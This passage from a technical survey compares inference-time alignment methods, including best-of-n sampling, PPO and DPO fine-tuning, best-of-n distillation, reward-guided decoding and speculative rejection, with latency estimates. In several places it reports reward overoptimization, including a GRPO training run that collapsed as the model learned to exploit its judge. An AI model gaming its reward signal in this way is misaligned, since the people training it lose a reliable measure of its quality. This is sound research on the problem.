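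PPO moved much further from the reference model than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score, which fits the theory that best-of-n is close to optimal at a given KL divergence. But best-of-n uses much more compute at decoding time. It needs about 60,000 samples to reach a divergence of 10, while a PPO model can go further and still generate only one response. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, their results were much more similar, and PPO's gold score peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

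Two follow-ups extend these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve also describes GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO and similar methods, so avoiding a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights responses using the formula for the optimal policy that PPO tries to approximate. For both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

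In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a different ranking from WebGPT's. They started with LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and used 10,000 preference pairs. With human judges, PPO raised the model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, calls PPO the most effective method in the study, which also included best-of-1,024.

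Under a Bradley–Terry model, AlpacaFarm's PPO model would beat the model it was fine-tuned from about 61% of the time, close to the 58% in WebGPT. PPO gained about as much in both studies, so the ranking of PPO and best-of-n changed because best-of-n did worse in AlpacaFarm. The most likely reasons are that AlpacaFarm used a much smaller reward model, less preference data, and an n large enough that best-of-n selected responses the reward model overrated. Its task also involved no web search, so extra samples couldn't retrieve new information.

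Much of AlpacaFarm's development work used simulated judges. Dubois and colleagues combined 13 of them, built from different models and prompts, and randomly reversed a quarter of the verdicts in the training data. The resulting ranking of methods correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but it was too consistent, and experiments with it gave misleading results about overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, so their curves may not apply exactly to human preferences.

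### Newer training methods

More recent training methods have narrowed the gap with best-of-n at equal KL divergence. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) compared GRPO, best-of-n and its own variant of PPO, using a larger model as a separate judge. GRPO and the PPO variant did about equally well, and both came close to best-of-n's trade-off between win rate and divergence.

Both methods judge a response relative to others for the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues show why this helps. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the same score could mean a high rank on one prompt and a mediocre rank on another. Ordinary PPO puts these scores on one scale, so it can give too much weight to prompts whose scores vary widely. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it compares responses only within a prompt.

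Policy-gradient training can still go badly wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three attempts to train a model using GRPO, with a judge model supplying the reward. The first run improved initially but collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge, the second levelled off early, and the third improved throughout. Human raters preferred the final model to GLM 5.2 56.3% of the time. The developers had predicted 56.5% from their automated arena, so the gain was not just an artefact of the automatic judge.

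*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, gives a theoretical comparison of best-of-n with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good responses and has no reward model. It studies the simplified task of generating strings of bits. If the model being trained can represent the correct solution, fine-tuning learns faster than best-of-n and is less affected by response length. If it can't, which method does better depends on the kind of failure.

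### Whether fine-tuning is free at inference

A fine-tuned model generates one response per request, and papers usually count its inference compute as one sample. For example, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes its fine-tuned model as n times as efficient as best-of-n and as using the same compute as the reference model. This is correct only if training does not change response length.

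Many reward models prefer longer responses, and language models trained with them learn to write longer responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence, rely more on simple features such as length. Beam's developers subtracted two penalties from the reward, one proportional to the length of the final answer and one for reasoning effort.

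The AlpacaEval model that combined fine-tuning with best-of-16 gave responses that were on average 567 characters longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. At about four characters per token, that is about 140 extra tokens, which take 2.8 seconds to decode at 20 milliseconds each. Training on preferences may explain only part of the difference, because these are two different models.

Response length can grow far more in reasoning models. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an open model released in January 2025, with GRPO, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Going from 500 tokens to 5,000 would lengthen the wait from 10 seconds to 100, nearly twice the p99 for best-of-64 in the lognormal example. Streaming doesn't help much if the system hides the reasoning. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, so the extra time improved accuracy on hard problems but not necessarily the preference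 win rate.

Fine-tuning loses its latency advantage over reranking if it makes responses long enough, and the threshold depends on how much response lengths vary. In the lognormal example, an 83% increase in length cancels the advantage over best-of-4. If lengths vary less, as some measurements suggest, a 40% increase is enough to cancel the advantage even over best-of-16.

Best-of-n can also favour long responses. Amini and colleagues print four summaries of the same Reddit post, of which the reference model's has 19 words, PPO's has 16 and best-of-100's has 37. One example is weak evidence about average lengths, but it illustrates that the length problem comes from the reward model and can affect either method.

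### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower system. A model distilled from best-of-n is meant to match its distribution of responses while generating only one sample per prompt. In the lognormal example, distilling best-of-16 would cut the median wait from 17 seconds to 6 if responses stayed the same length. The system could also stream the text.

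The obvious approach is to run best-of-n on many prompts and train the model on the selected responses. AlpacaFarm included this method under the name expert iteration. Amini and colleagues also tried it and found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

Their own method, variational best-of-n, uses the fact that best-of-n makes a response of rank $u$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that factor is $(n-1)\log u$. Best-of-n is therefore the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective if the reward is $\log u$ and the penalty strength is 1/(n−1):

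$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)]-\frac{1}{n-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

PPO can optimize this objective with almost no modification. Because the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile, raising a response from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while raising it from the median to the 99th percentile adds only 0.7. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid bad responses.

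To estimate $u$, Amini and colleagues sample responses from the reference model before training, then count how many score below each new response. The estimates stopped changing noticeably at about 250 samples per prompt. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one processor, gave competitive results. Imitating a larger n takes no extra computation, since n only sets the strength of the penalty.

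Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND (best-of-n distillation), which trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution by minimizing an average of the forward and backward KL divergences. The forward divergence trains the model to imitate best-of-n's choices and encourages variety. The backward divergence leads to a policy-gradient update like the one above and concentrates the model on the most likely good responses. On news summaries, training on both brought the model close to best-of-n by either measure, while training on only one left the other higher.

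BOND also doesn't require fixing n in advance. Each round trains the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from the previous round's model, which doubles n, so ten rounds give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, trains the model to imitate the best of two responses from an anchor model, which slowly follows the model in training. A new response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, the same as under the $\log u$ reward.

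On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues compare J-BOND with other training methods but do not report a win rate against best-of-n sampling.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use the worst sample as well as the best. Their loss combines imitation of the best response with a term for how strongly the model should favour the best over the worst. Under true best-of-n, the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

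$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

or about 18 for n = 8. Training towards this known target, instead of simply pushing the two apart, tells the model when to stop. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change to other aspects of the responses.

Amini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much of best-of-n's win rate a fine-tuned model can keep. They trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, set n to 100 and used a larger reward model as a separate judge. Best-of-100 itself had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the responses are. Variational best-of-n came closest, clearly beating PPO at low temperatures and roughly matching it at high ones. BoNBoN was competitive only at low temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with Gui and colleagues' more favourable results,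 though each team's own fine-tuning method did best in its own tests.

For the Reddit post mentioned above, the judge's scores were 3.08 for the reference model, 4.59 for PPO, 6.79 for variational best-of-n and 9.18 for real best-of-n. Variational best-of-n kept about 61% of real best-of-n's improvement over the reference model in this case, and PPO kept about 25%. In theory, a model that reproduced the best-of-n distribution exactly would have the same win rate, so the shortfall comes from imperfect training.

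A distilled model also needs retraining whenever preferences change, which *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes as a drawback of learning-based methods in general.

### Training a model for best-of-n sampling

An operator can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model, sampling several responses from it and keeping the best. In theory, if the model imitates best-of-4 perfectly, the best of four of its responses is equivalent to best-of-16 from the reference model. The win rate could then reach 94% with the decoding latency of only four samples.

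In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling from their PPO model was hardly better than best-of-n sampling from the reference model. They suggested that PPO and best-of-n sampling exploited the same errors in the reward model, and that PPO had made the responses less varied, leaving less to choose from. They proposed changing the training objective to suit later best-of-n sampling.

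InfAlign does this by changing the reward. Balashankar and colleagues measure the win rate after sampling, comparing the best of N responses from the trained model with the best of N from the reference model. If $F(u)$ is the probability that the trained model's response has a rank of at most $u$ among the reference model's, then

$$\text{win rate after best-of-}N=1-N\int_0^1F(u)^N\,u^{N-1}\,du.$$

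An unchanged model has $F(u)=u$ and scores 50%. The perfect imitator of best-of-4 has $F(u)=u^4$ and scores 80% when N = 4.

They prove that ordinary KL-regularized training with a suitably transformed reward can maximize this win rate minus the usual divergence penalty. For best-of-N, the right transformation doesn't depend on the language model or the reward model, so they could search for it in a simple simulation. An exponential of the rank, $e^{10u}$, was almost optimal for N = 4.

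This reward gives more weight to improvements near the top of the ranking, the opposite of the $\log u$ used in distillation. Raising a response's rank from 0.9 to 1 increases the reward 55 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. A model that writes a single response has to avoid bad ones. With four attempts, a bad response does little harm because the selection step will probably discard it, and an occasional excellent one is much more valuable.

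The practical method estimates each response's rank from 100 reference responses to the same prompt, applies the exponential and then runs PPO. Balashankar and colleagues tested it on Google's PaLM-2 S against ordinary PPO, BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, a relative of DPO. After best-of-4 sampling, its win rate was up to 3% higher than that of the best competing method on Anthropic's helpfulness data and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

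The N assumed in training need not exactly match the N used at decoding. On the helpfulness data, $e^{5u}$ worked better for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4, but both beat the other methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. An operator could therefore train one model and use fewer samples when the servers are busy.

Other methods include the selection step in training. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes several that sample k responses to each prompt and reward only the best. To reduce noise, some subtract the group's average reward and others subtract the second-best reward, so that the final reward is only the best response's lead over the runner-up. None of these methods reduces the latency of best-of-n, since the model still has to generate several responses to each request.

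## Experiments that steer a response token by token or block by block

Guided decoding scores a response while it is incomplete, whereas best-of-n scores only finished responses. Its win rate therefore depends on how well a prefix scorer can predict the final reward when most of the response is unwritten. This prediction has been fairly easy when the reward is response length and much harder when it is human preference.

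### How a prefix scorer works

Mudgal and colleagues define the value of an unfinished response as the average reward it would get if the reference model wrote the rest:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\,\sim\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,\,y_{\le t}+\text{rest})\big].$$

They then choose the probabilities of the next token $z$ to maximize its expected value, multiplied by a strength λ, minus the KL divergence from the reference model's own next-token probabilities. The solution has the same form as the optimal policy for whole responses:

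$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,e^{\lambda V(x,y_{\le t},z)}.$$

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens, and the finished responses that follow from them have average rewards of 0 and 1. The probabilities become 36% and 64% with λ = 1, and 7% and 93% with λ = 3.

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly, so the prefix scorer has to learn it. Mudgal and colleagues tried two training methods. CD-FUDGE, which adapts a method from 2021, has the reference model write complete responses and labels every prefix with the reward that its response eventually got. A single response is a noisy guide to the average, but the errors cancel over many responses. CD-Q uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later:

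$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\sum_z\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,y_{\le t},z).$$

At the end of a response, the value is the reward. Training moves the scorer's estimate for each prefix towards the average of its estimates one token later, so information about the reward spreads backwards from the end. CD-Q can learn from stored responses written by any model, but it needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

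During decoding, tokenwise control applies the formula for π at every token, while blockwise selection uses the scorer to choose one of K continuations, each M tokens long.

### Tests against fine-tuning and best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues ran most of their tests on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared methods at equal KL divergence. Their simplest test used response length as the reward. Blockwise selection with six candidates per block produced responses about as long as those from best-of-50. Both methods, as well as tokenwise control, did better than models fine-tuned with PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise selection worked much less well with the CD-FUDGE scorer, probably because its length predictions were far noisier than CD-Q's.

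Steering responses toward human preferences was harder. A larger PaLM 2 model judged how helpful and harmless the responses were. Tokenwise control barely improved on the fine-tuned models, while blockwise selection clearly beat PPO and IPO but did not match best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection again beat IPO and fell short of best-of-n. Part of the problem was that the scorers were less accurate than the reward model they had learned from. When Mudgal and colleagues used them to pick the better of two finished responses from a test set, both scorers were right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

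Mudgal and colleagues also paired the scorer with a different PaLM 2 model without retraining it, and it worked about as well as best-of-n. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made responses longer, which would also make them slower to generate. Subtracting a length reward during decoding removed the increase in length but lowered the win rate.

Blockwise selection also combines well with fine-tuning. With a DPO model, it needed 8 candidates per block to reach roughly the same quality and divergence as with 32 candidates from the reference model. But when Mudgal and colleagues ran blockwise selection and best-of-n on the same DPO model with four candidates each, their win rates were about equal. For preferences, then, the main advantage of blockwise selection over best-of-n is that it can show text sooner.

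### What repeated selection costs

Each block is a small best-of-K choice, and the KL divergences of successive choices add up. For a response of L tokens, Mudgal and colleagues use the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\left(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil\frac{L}{M}\right\rceil.$$

With six candidates, each choice adds at most 0.96. A response of 256 tokens has eight blocks of 32, so the total is at most about 7.7.

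| | Best-of-6 | Blockwise, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Scoring calls | 1 | 8 |
| KL bound | 0.96 | 7.7 |

The model generates the same amount of text either way, but the bound on how far it can move from the reference model is eight times as high with blockwise selection. Best-of-n would need about 5,800 samples to reach the same bound. Some of that movement is useful, since it is how six candidates could match best-of-50 on length. But long responses may drift too far. The bound exceeds 10 for responses longer than 320 tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues considered models above 10 to be overfitting.

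The bound on KL divergence grows faster with smaller blocks, reaching about 31 for 256 tokens with 8-token blocks. In the helpfulness test, smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL bound. Part of this may be an artefact of the formula, which overstates the divergence when there are few plausible continuations, as is often the case for short blocks.

The published results may also overstate how well the method works on long text. Mudgal and colleagues put the divergence at about 2.5 for 8 candidates and 5 for 32, which fits the bound if responses were about two blocks long. They leave a rigorous study of throughput, latency and performance to later work.

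### Scoring candidates with an ordinary reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can skip the prefix scorer and apply the reward model to unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did this at every token. Their method takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far and calculates

$$s(z)=\mathrm{LM}(z)+w\,r(x,y_{<t},z),$$

where LM(z) is the language model's own score for the token and w sets the strength of the guidance. It then picks the highest-scoring token or samples among the candidates.

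With k = 10, every token requires one pass of the language model and ten evaluations by the reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered responses of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at least as good as those from greedy decoding 64.3% of the time. Because this win-or-tie rate counts ties as wins, two equally good methods that tied on 20% of prompts would each score 60%, so 64.3% may be only a modest improvement.

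ARGS is slow. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 14 seconds per prompt with models of about 8 billion parameters. An ordinary 128-token response would take 2.6 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token. In a separate test on 50 prompts, ARGS took an average of 29.5 seconds with 10 candidates and 54.7 seconds with 20, and the extra candidates did not increase the average reward.

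*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises Controlled Decoding for a different reason. Controlled Decoding's value function assumes that the unmodified reference model will write the rest of the response, although the guided model will. It may therefore undervalue a token that leads to excellent text under guidance if the reference model usually continues it badly. *Transfer Q* instead uses a model that is already aligned, for example with DPO, to continue the response from each candidate token, and estimates the token's value from the reward model's score for the finished text. GPT-4 rated the responses as good as or better than Controlled Decoding's in up to 67.3% of comparisons.

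Completing each candidate before scoring it gives the reward model better input but takes a great deal of computation. If the aligned model writes one full continuation for each of ten candidate tokens at every step, a 128-token response requires about 81,000 extra tokens. Even if the ten continuations run in parallel, the system needs more than 8,000 additional sequential steps, which take nearly three minutes at 20 milliseconds each. Shorter continuations would reduce the computation, but the reward model would then score unfinished text.

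*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (CARDS, 2024) reduces the number of evaluations instead. The language model writes a segment that is a complete unit of meaning, the reward model scores the response so far, and the system accepts the segment or tries again. *TreeBoN* (2024) points out that this assumes a high-scoring prefix leads to a high-scoring response. In the throughput test by Quamar and colleagues described earlier, CARDS ran at a little over half the speed of ordinary sampling, a much smaller slowdown than ARGS would cause.

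### Guidance from one extra pass per token

Calling a reward model ten times per token is unnecessary if a single pass can score the whole vocabulary. *GenARM* (2024) achieves this with a reward model that has the structure of a language model. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model assigns to its tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

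Developers train it on ordinary comparisons between whole responses. Because it predicts a probability for every possible next token, the system can combine it directly with the language model:

$$\pi(z)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)^{\alpha}\,\pi_r(z)^{\beta}.$$

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, use the same formula but train the guiding model differently. They argue that GenARM has to spread one preference label over all the tokens in a response, so it rewards words such as "and" or "the" along with those that made people prefer the response. To find the words that matter, they prompt the language model to act as a helpful assistant and then as a lazy one, and compare the probabilities it gives each token in a human-rated response. Tokens with similar probabilities under both prompts get no reward. The others get a positive reward if people preferred the response and a negative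 one if they rejected it.

The guiding model is then trained on every stretch of consecutive tokens, so that its probability of writing a stretch equals the text's value after the stretch divided by its value before it. A response of 128 tokens has 8,256 such stretches, whereas a human comparison gives one label for a pair of responses. Without this part of the training, LLMdoctor's win rate against DPO fell from 61.0% to 53.2%.

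Shen and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these methods. They used GPT-4o to judge responses from versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 300 helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The win rates below count each tie as half a win.

| Method | What the system scores | How often | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | The text so far plus each of 10 candidate tokens | Every token | 26.2% |
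| Transfer Q | Continuations of each of 10 candidate tokens | Every token | 33.4% |
| CARDS | The text so far plus a new segment | Every 16 tokens | 41.6% |
| GenARM | All possible next tokens | Every token | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | All possible next tokens | Every token | 61.0% |

The methods that call a reward model most often did worst. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so GenARM and DPO were roughly level. LLMdoctor led DPO by more than that, but its own developers ran the test. They also gave CARDS fixed 16-token segments instead of segments based on meaning, which may have hurt its results.

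LLMdoctor also won 82.3% of comparisons with best-of-16. Under a Bradley–Terry model, DPO would then beat best-of-16 about 75% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues found that best-of-n outperformed DPO on length at equal KL divergence. Shen and colleagues did not match the methods on KL divergence, so their DPO model may have moved much further from the reference model than best-of-16 can.

These experiments do not report generation times. Both LLMdoctor and GenARM run the guiding model once per token, so the added delay depends on that model's size. If the two models run one after the other, a 7-billion-parameter guide adds about 10% to the decoding time of a 70-billion-parameter model, since it has a tenth as many weights to read. With the smaller model as guide, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 reached a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, compared with 82.0% for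 the same model after DPO. Both win rates are measured against the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 before preference training.

### Using a DPO model as its own guide

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the two models a developer already has after DPO training, the aligned model and the reference model it started from, so it needs no separate guiding model. The ratio of the aligned model's probability for a token to the reference model's indicates how strongly training favoured that token. At each step, the method picks the token with the highest ratio, ignoring any token less than a tenth as likely as the aligned model's top choice.

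Suppose the aligned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02, and the reference model gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.001. Greedy decoding would choose the first. The ratios of aligned to reference probability are 0.83, 3 and 20, but the third token falls below the cutoff of 0.05, so alignment-aware decoding chooses the second. The cutoff is necessary because DPO can multiply a tiny probability many times without the model having learned anything reliable about the token.

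An aligned model's probabilities still partly reflect the reference model's. Even the optimal policy can assign a higher probability to a worse response if the reference model made that response much more likely to begin with. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes this advantage.

Generating each token requires a pass through both models. On one graphics processor, Berdoz and colleagues measured about half the throughput of greedy decoding, or 0.59 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. With each model on its own processor, throughput was about 0.75 times that of greedy decoding. A 500-token response that normally takes 10 seconds would therefore take about 20 seconds on one processor or 13 on two, and the user could read it as it appeared.

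These are the win rates of alignment-aware decoding according to three kinds of judge, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

| Judge | Against greedy decoding from the DPO model | Against best-of-2 from the DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 75% |
| People | 58.7% | 73.5% |

The advantage over greedy decoding was smaller in the human ratings than with either automatic judge. The human study had only 502 judgments. If these were split evenly among its four comparisons, the 58.7% win rate has a margin of error of almost nine points and is barely distinguishable from a tie. The larger win rate against best-of-2 is less impressive than it looks, because human raters rated best-of-2 below greedy decoding.

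On two of three datasets, best-of-50 had a lower average reward than alignment-aware decoding, even though the same reward model picked best-of-50's responses and scored both methods. On the third, best-of-4 matched alignment-aware decoding with about twice the computation. The gains from alignment-aware decoding were smaller when Berdoz and colleagues had updated all of the DPO model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and results with PPO models were mixed. The method depends on a relation between the two models' probabilities that PPO doesn't preserve.

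### Why unfinished text is hard to score

Candidates for the next few tokens usually differ much less in eventual quality than complete responses do, so a scoring error of the same size misranks them more often. Suppose the 256 tokens of a response contribute equally and independently to its quality, and the quality of complete responses has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is then 0.35 among candidates for a 32-token block and 0.06 among candidates for a single token. A scorer whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every length would correctly rank 85% of pairs of complete responses, 70% of pairs of blocks and 54% of pairs of tokens. Real scorers may do better on tokens, since candidates that share nearly all their text probably share some of the error too.

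Blockwise selection can make up for this by choosing eight times. In the example, choosing among six candidates per block improves quality about as much as best-of-60 does. If the scorer's error doubles, it matches only best-of-14 with the same error. This may be why blockwise selection did so well on length, which a scorer can predict accurately, and lost its advantage when the reward was a noisy estimate of human preference.

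An ordinary reward model is also at a disadvantage because it was trained on finished responses. In the version of ARGS that Wang and colleagues tested, the system adds an end marker after each candidate token, so the reward model scores unfinished text as if it were complete. A good response may score badly early on if it opens with a dull definition or a necessary caveat.

The guiding signal also tends to be weakest at the start of a response. Shen and colleagues measured how strongly each method distinguished the next word of a preferred response from the most likely alternative. For GenARM and DPO, the signal started low and grew as the response got longer, while LLMdoctor's stayed high throughout. They rescaled each method's signal separately, so the results show how each signal changes over a response but not which is most accurate. Early errors matter most when the system streams its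 response and can't revise the opening.

### Too much guidance

A system that follows unreliable scores too closely produces worse text. Khanov and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the reward model eventually lowered even the reward of the finished responses, and they suspect that strong guidance favours short-term gains. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a user asks for JavaScript code to convert the number 31 to binary, and ARGS responds with a repetitive list of other numbers to convert. This is a single example from a competing paper, but one would expect this kind of failure when each token looks good on its own.

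Reward overoptimization is harder to notice because the average reward keeps rising. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the guidance in ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the reward increased, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided model's fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at a low level prevented this decline.

A cap treats all responses above it as equally good, so Wang and colleagues developed a more selective method that replaces the reward with an S-shaped curve between zero and a fixed maximum, centred on a threshold for each prompt. The threshold is the average quality the guided model would achieve if every response above it got the maximum reward and every response below it got nothing.

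In one example, a model gives a politically slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2, respectively. Ordinary guidance with β = 1 raises the neutral share only to 23%. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. The larger gap overcomes the model's initial bias, and the fixed maximum limits how far the model can drift.

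In tests on two models and two datasets, GPT-4 rated the reshaped versions of ARGS and Controlled Decoding as good as or better than the originals in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Reshaping added about 0.03 seconds to the time ARGS takes to generate a 128-token response. It added no decoding time to Controlled Decoding, which applies it while training the scorer.

Reshaping can't make up for a scorer that has learned too little. Wang and colleagues left Controlled Decoding out of their tests on Llama 3 8B because the ordinary version did not improve on the unguided model. They tried two reward models, several scorer designs and twice as much training data, but the best result was a negligible gain. They suspect that the learned scorer failed to generalise to new prompts. ARGS avoids this problem by using the reward model directly, and it raised the same model's average reward on the helpfulness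 and harmlessness prompts from −0.24 to 1.87, but it takes much longer to generate a response.

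## Timed tests of beam search, early pruning and draft models

Researchers have timed methods more often for mathematical reasoning than for preferences. They have tested several ways to search many candidates faster, such as discarding weak ones early or having a small model write the easy parts. Most of these tests count correct answers, so they provide more evidence about latency than about win rate.

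### Two kinds of beam search

Beam search was originally a method for finding probable text. It keeps the k unfinished texts to which the model assigns the highest probability, extends each by one token and again keeps the top k. This needs no reward model, and it doesn't align the model with anyone's preferences. The most probable long text is often dull or repetitive.

Reward-guided beam search ranks the unfinished texts by a reward model's score instead. In their work on latency and token use, Huang and colleagues describe a version with three settings: the number of beams N, the branching factor W and the maximum depth D.

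1. The model writes up to W possible next steps for each of the N unfinished solutions.
2. A process reward model scores every extended solution.
3. The software keeps the N highest-scoring solutions and discards the rest.
4. After at most D rounds, N finished solutions remain, and a majority vote among them decides the answer.

A process reward model is a kind of prefix scorer for reasoning. It rates each step, so it can compare solutions before they reach an answer. A majority vote makes no sense for essays or advice, so the system could return the highest-scoring response instead.

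With N = 4 and W = 4, each round produces 16 candidate steps. Ten rounds produce 160 steps, the same number as best-of-16 with ten-step solutions. The extra delay comes from calling the scorer ten times and waiting for the longest candidate in each round. Blockwise selection is the special case with one beam and fixed-length blocks.

### Choosing a method for each question

Huang and colleagues timed these methods on a single Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, generated solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored them. The measured time included generation and scoring but not loading the models. Beam search was the most accurate method, but it used far more tokens and time than best-of-n or majority voting. The choice of models may have exaggerated the difference, because the scorer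 was almost five times as large as the generator and beam search called it repeatedly.

Many questions don't need such an expensive search. Huang and colleagues therefore built a router that picks a method and its settings for each question before generation starts. It chooses the strategy with the highest utility:

$$\text{utility}=\text{accuracy}-\lambda_T\times\text{tokens}-\lambda_L\times\text{latency}.$$

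The three quantities on the right are predictions, and accuracy here means the probability of a correct answer. The operator sets the two penalties, $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_L$.

Suppose that beam search takes 40 seconds, best-of-8 takes 8 seconds, and the operator would accept ten more seconds of waiting for five more percentage points of accuracy. The latency penalty is then 0.20 for beam search and 0.04 for best-of-8, and each method's utility is its predicted accuracy minus its penalty. On an easy question, where beam search has a predicted accuracy of 95% and best-of-8 has 90%, best-of-8 has the higher utility, 0.86 to 0.75. On a hard question, where the predicted accuracies are 45% for beam search and 15% for best-of-8, beam search has the higher utility, 0.25 to 0.11.

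The router uses a small neural network to predict each strategy's accuracy from a numerical summary of the question and the strategy's settings. For tokens and latency, it uses each strategy's average on the training questions. With no penalty on tokens, the router reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question, while the fixed strategies levelled off at lower accuracies. As the penalties increased, it chose beam search less often and drew fewer samples.

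Replacing the average times with the true ones barely changed the results. But an operator with a limit on p99 latency would need to predict the spread of times as well as the average. The utility formula could use a preference score instead of accuracy, although Huang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

### Starting many responses and dropping the worst

Best-of-n leaves much of a GPU's memory empty at first. The stored state for each response grows with every token, so a GPU that can only just hold 120 complete responses has room for thousands of short beginnings. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses this spare memory to start far more responses than the GPU could finish. When memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores all the unfinished responses, and the method drops a fixed share α with the lowest scores. The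 rest continue, and the process repeats when memory fills again. The method returns the highest-scoring finished response.

Suppose a GPU has room for 240,000 tokens, enough for 120 responses of 2,000 tokens each, and α is 0.5. Speculative Rejection can start 3,840 responses and generate about 62 tokens of each before memory fills. The surviving 1,920 can grow to 125 tokens, the next 960 to 250, and so on until 120 responses reach their full length. This takes 840,000 tokens in total, while Best-of-3,840 would take 7.7 million, about nine times as many. Both need 2,000 sequential decoding steps, but Speculative Rejection must also pause five times for scoring.

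Unlike beam search, this method never branches. The surviving candidates are independent samples, so they don't share an opening. Scoring is also easier than in blockwise selection, because the scorer only has to keep the eventual winner in the top half rather than pick a single continuation.

Early scores predict final ones to some extent. For a question about how to break into a bank account, a response that began by refusing scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when complete. One that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. In an example with 1,000 responses, stopping every response whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. Nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so the method drops a fixed share of the responses instead.

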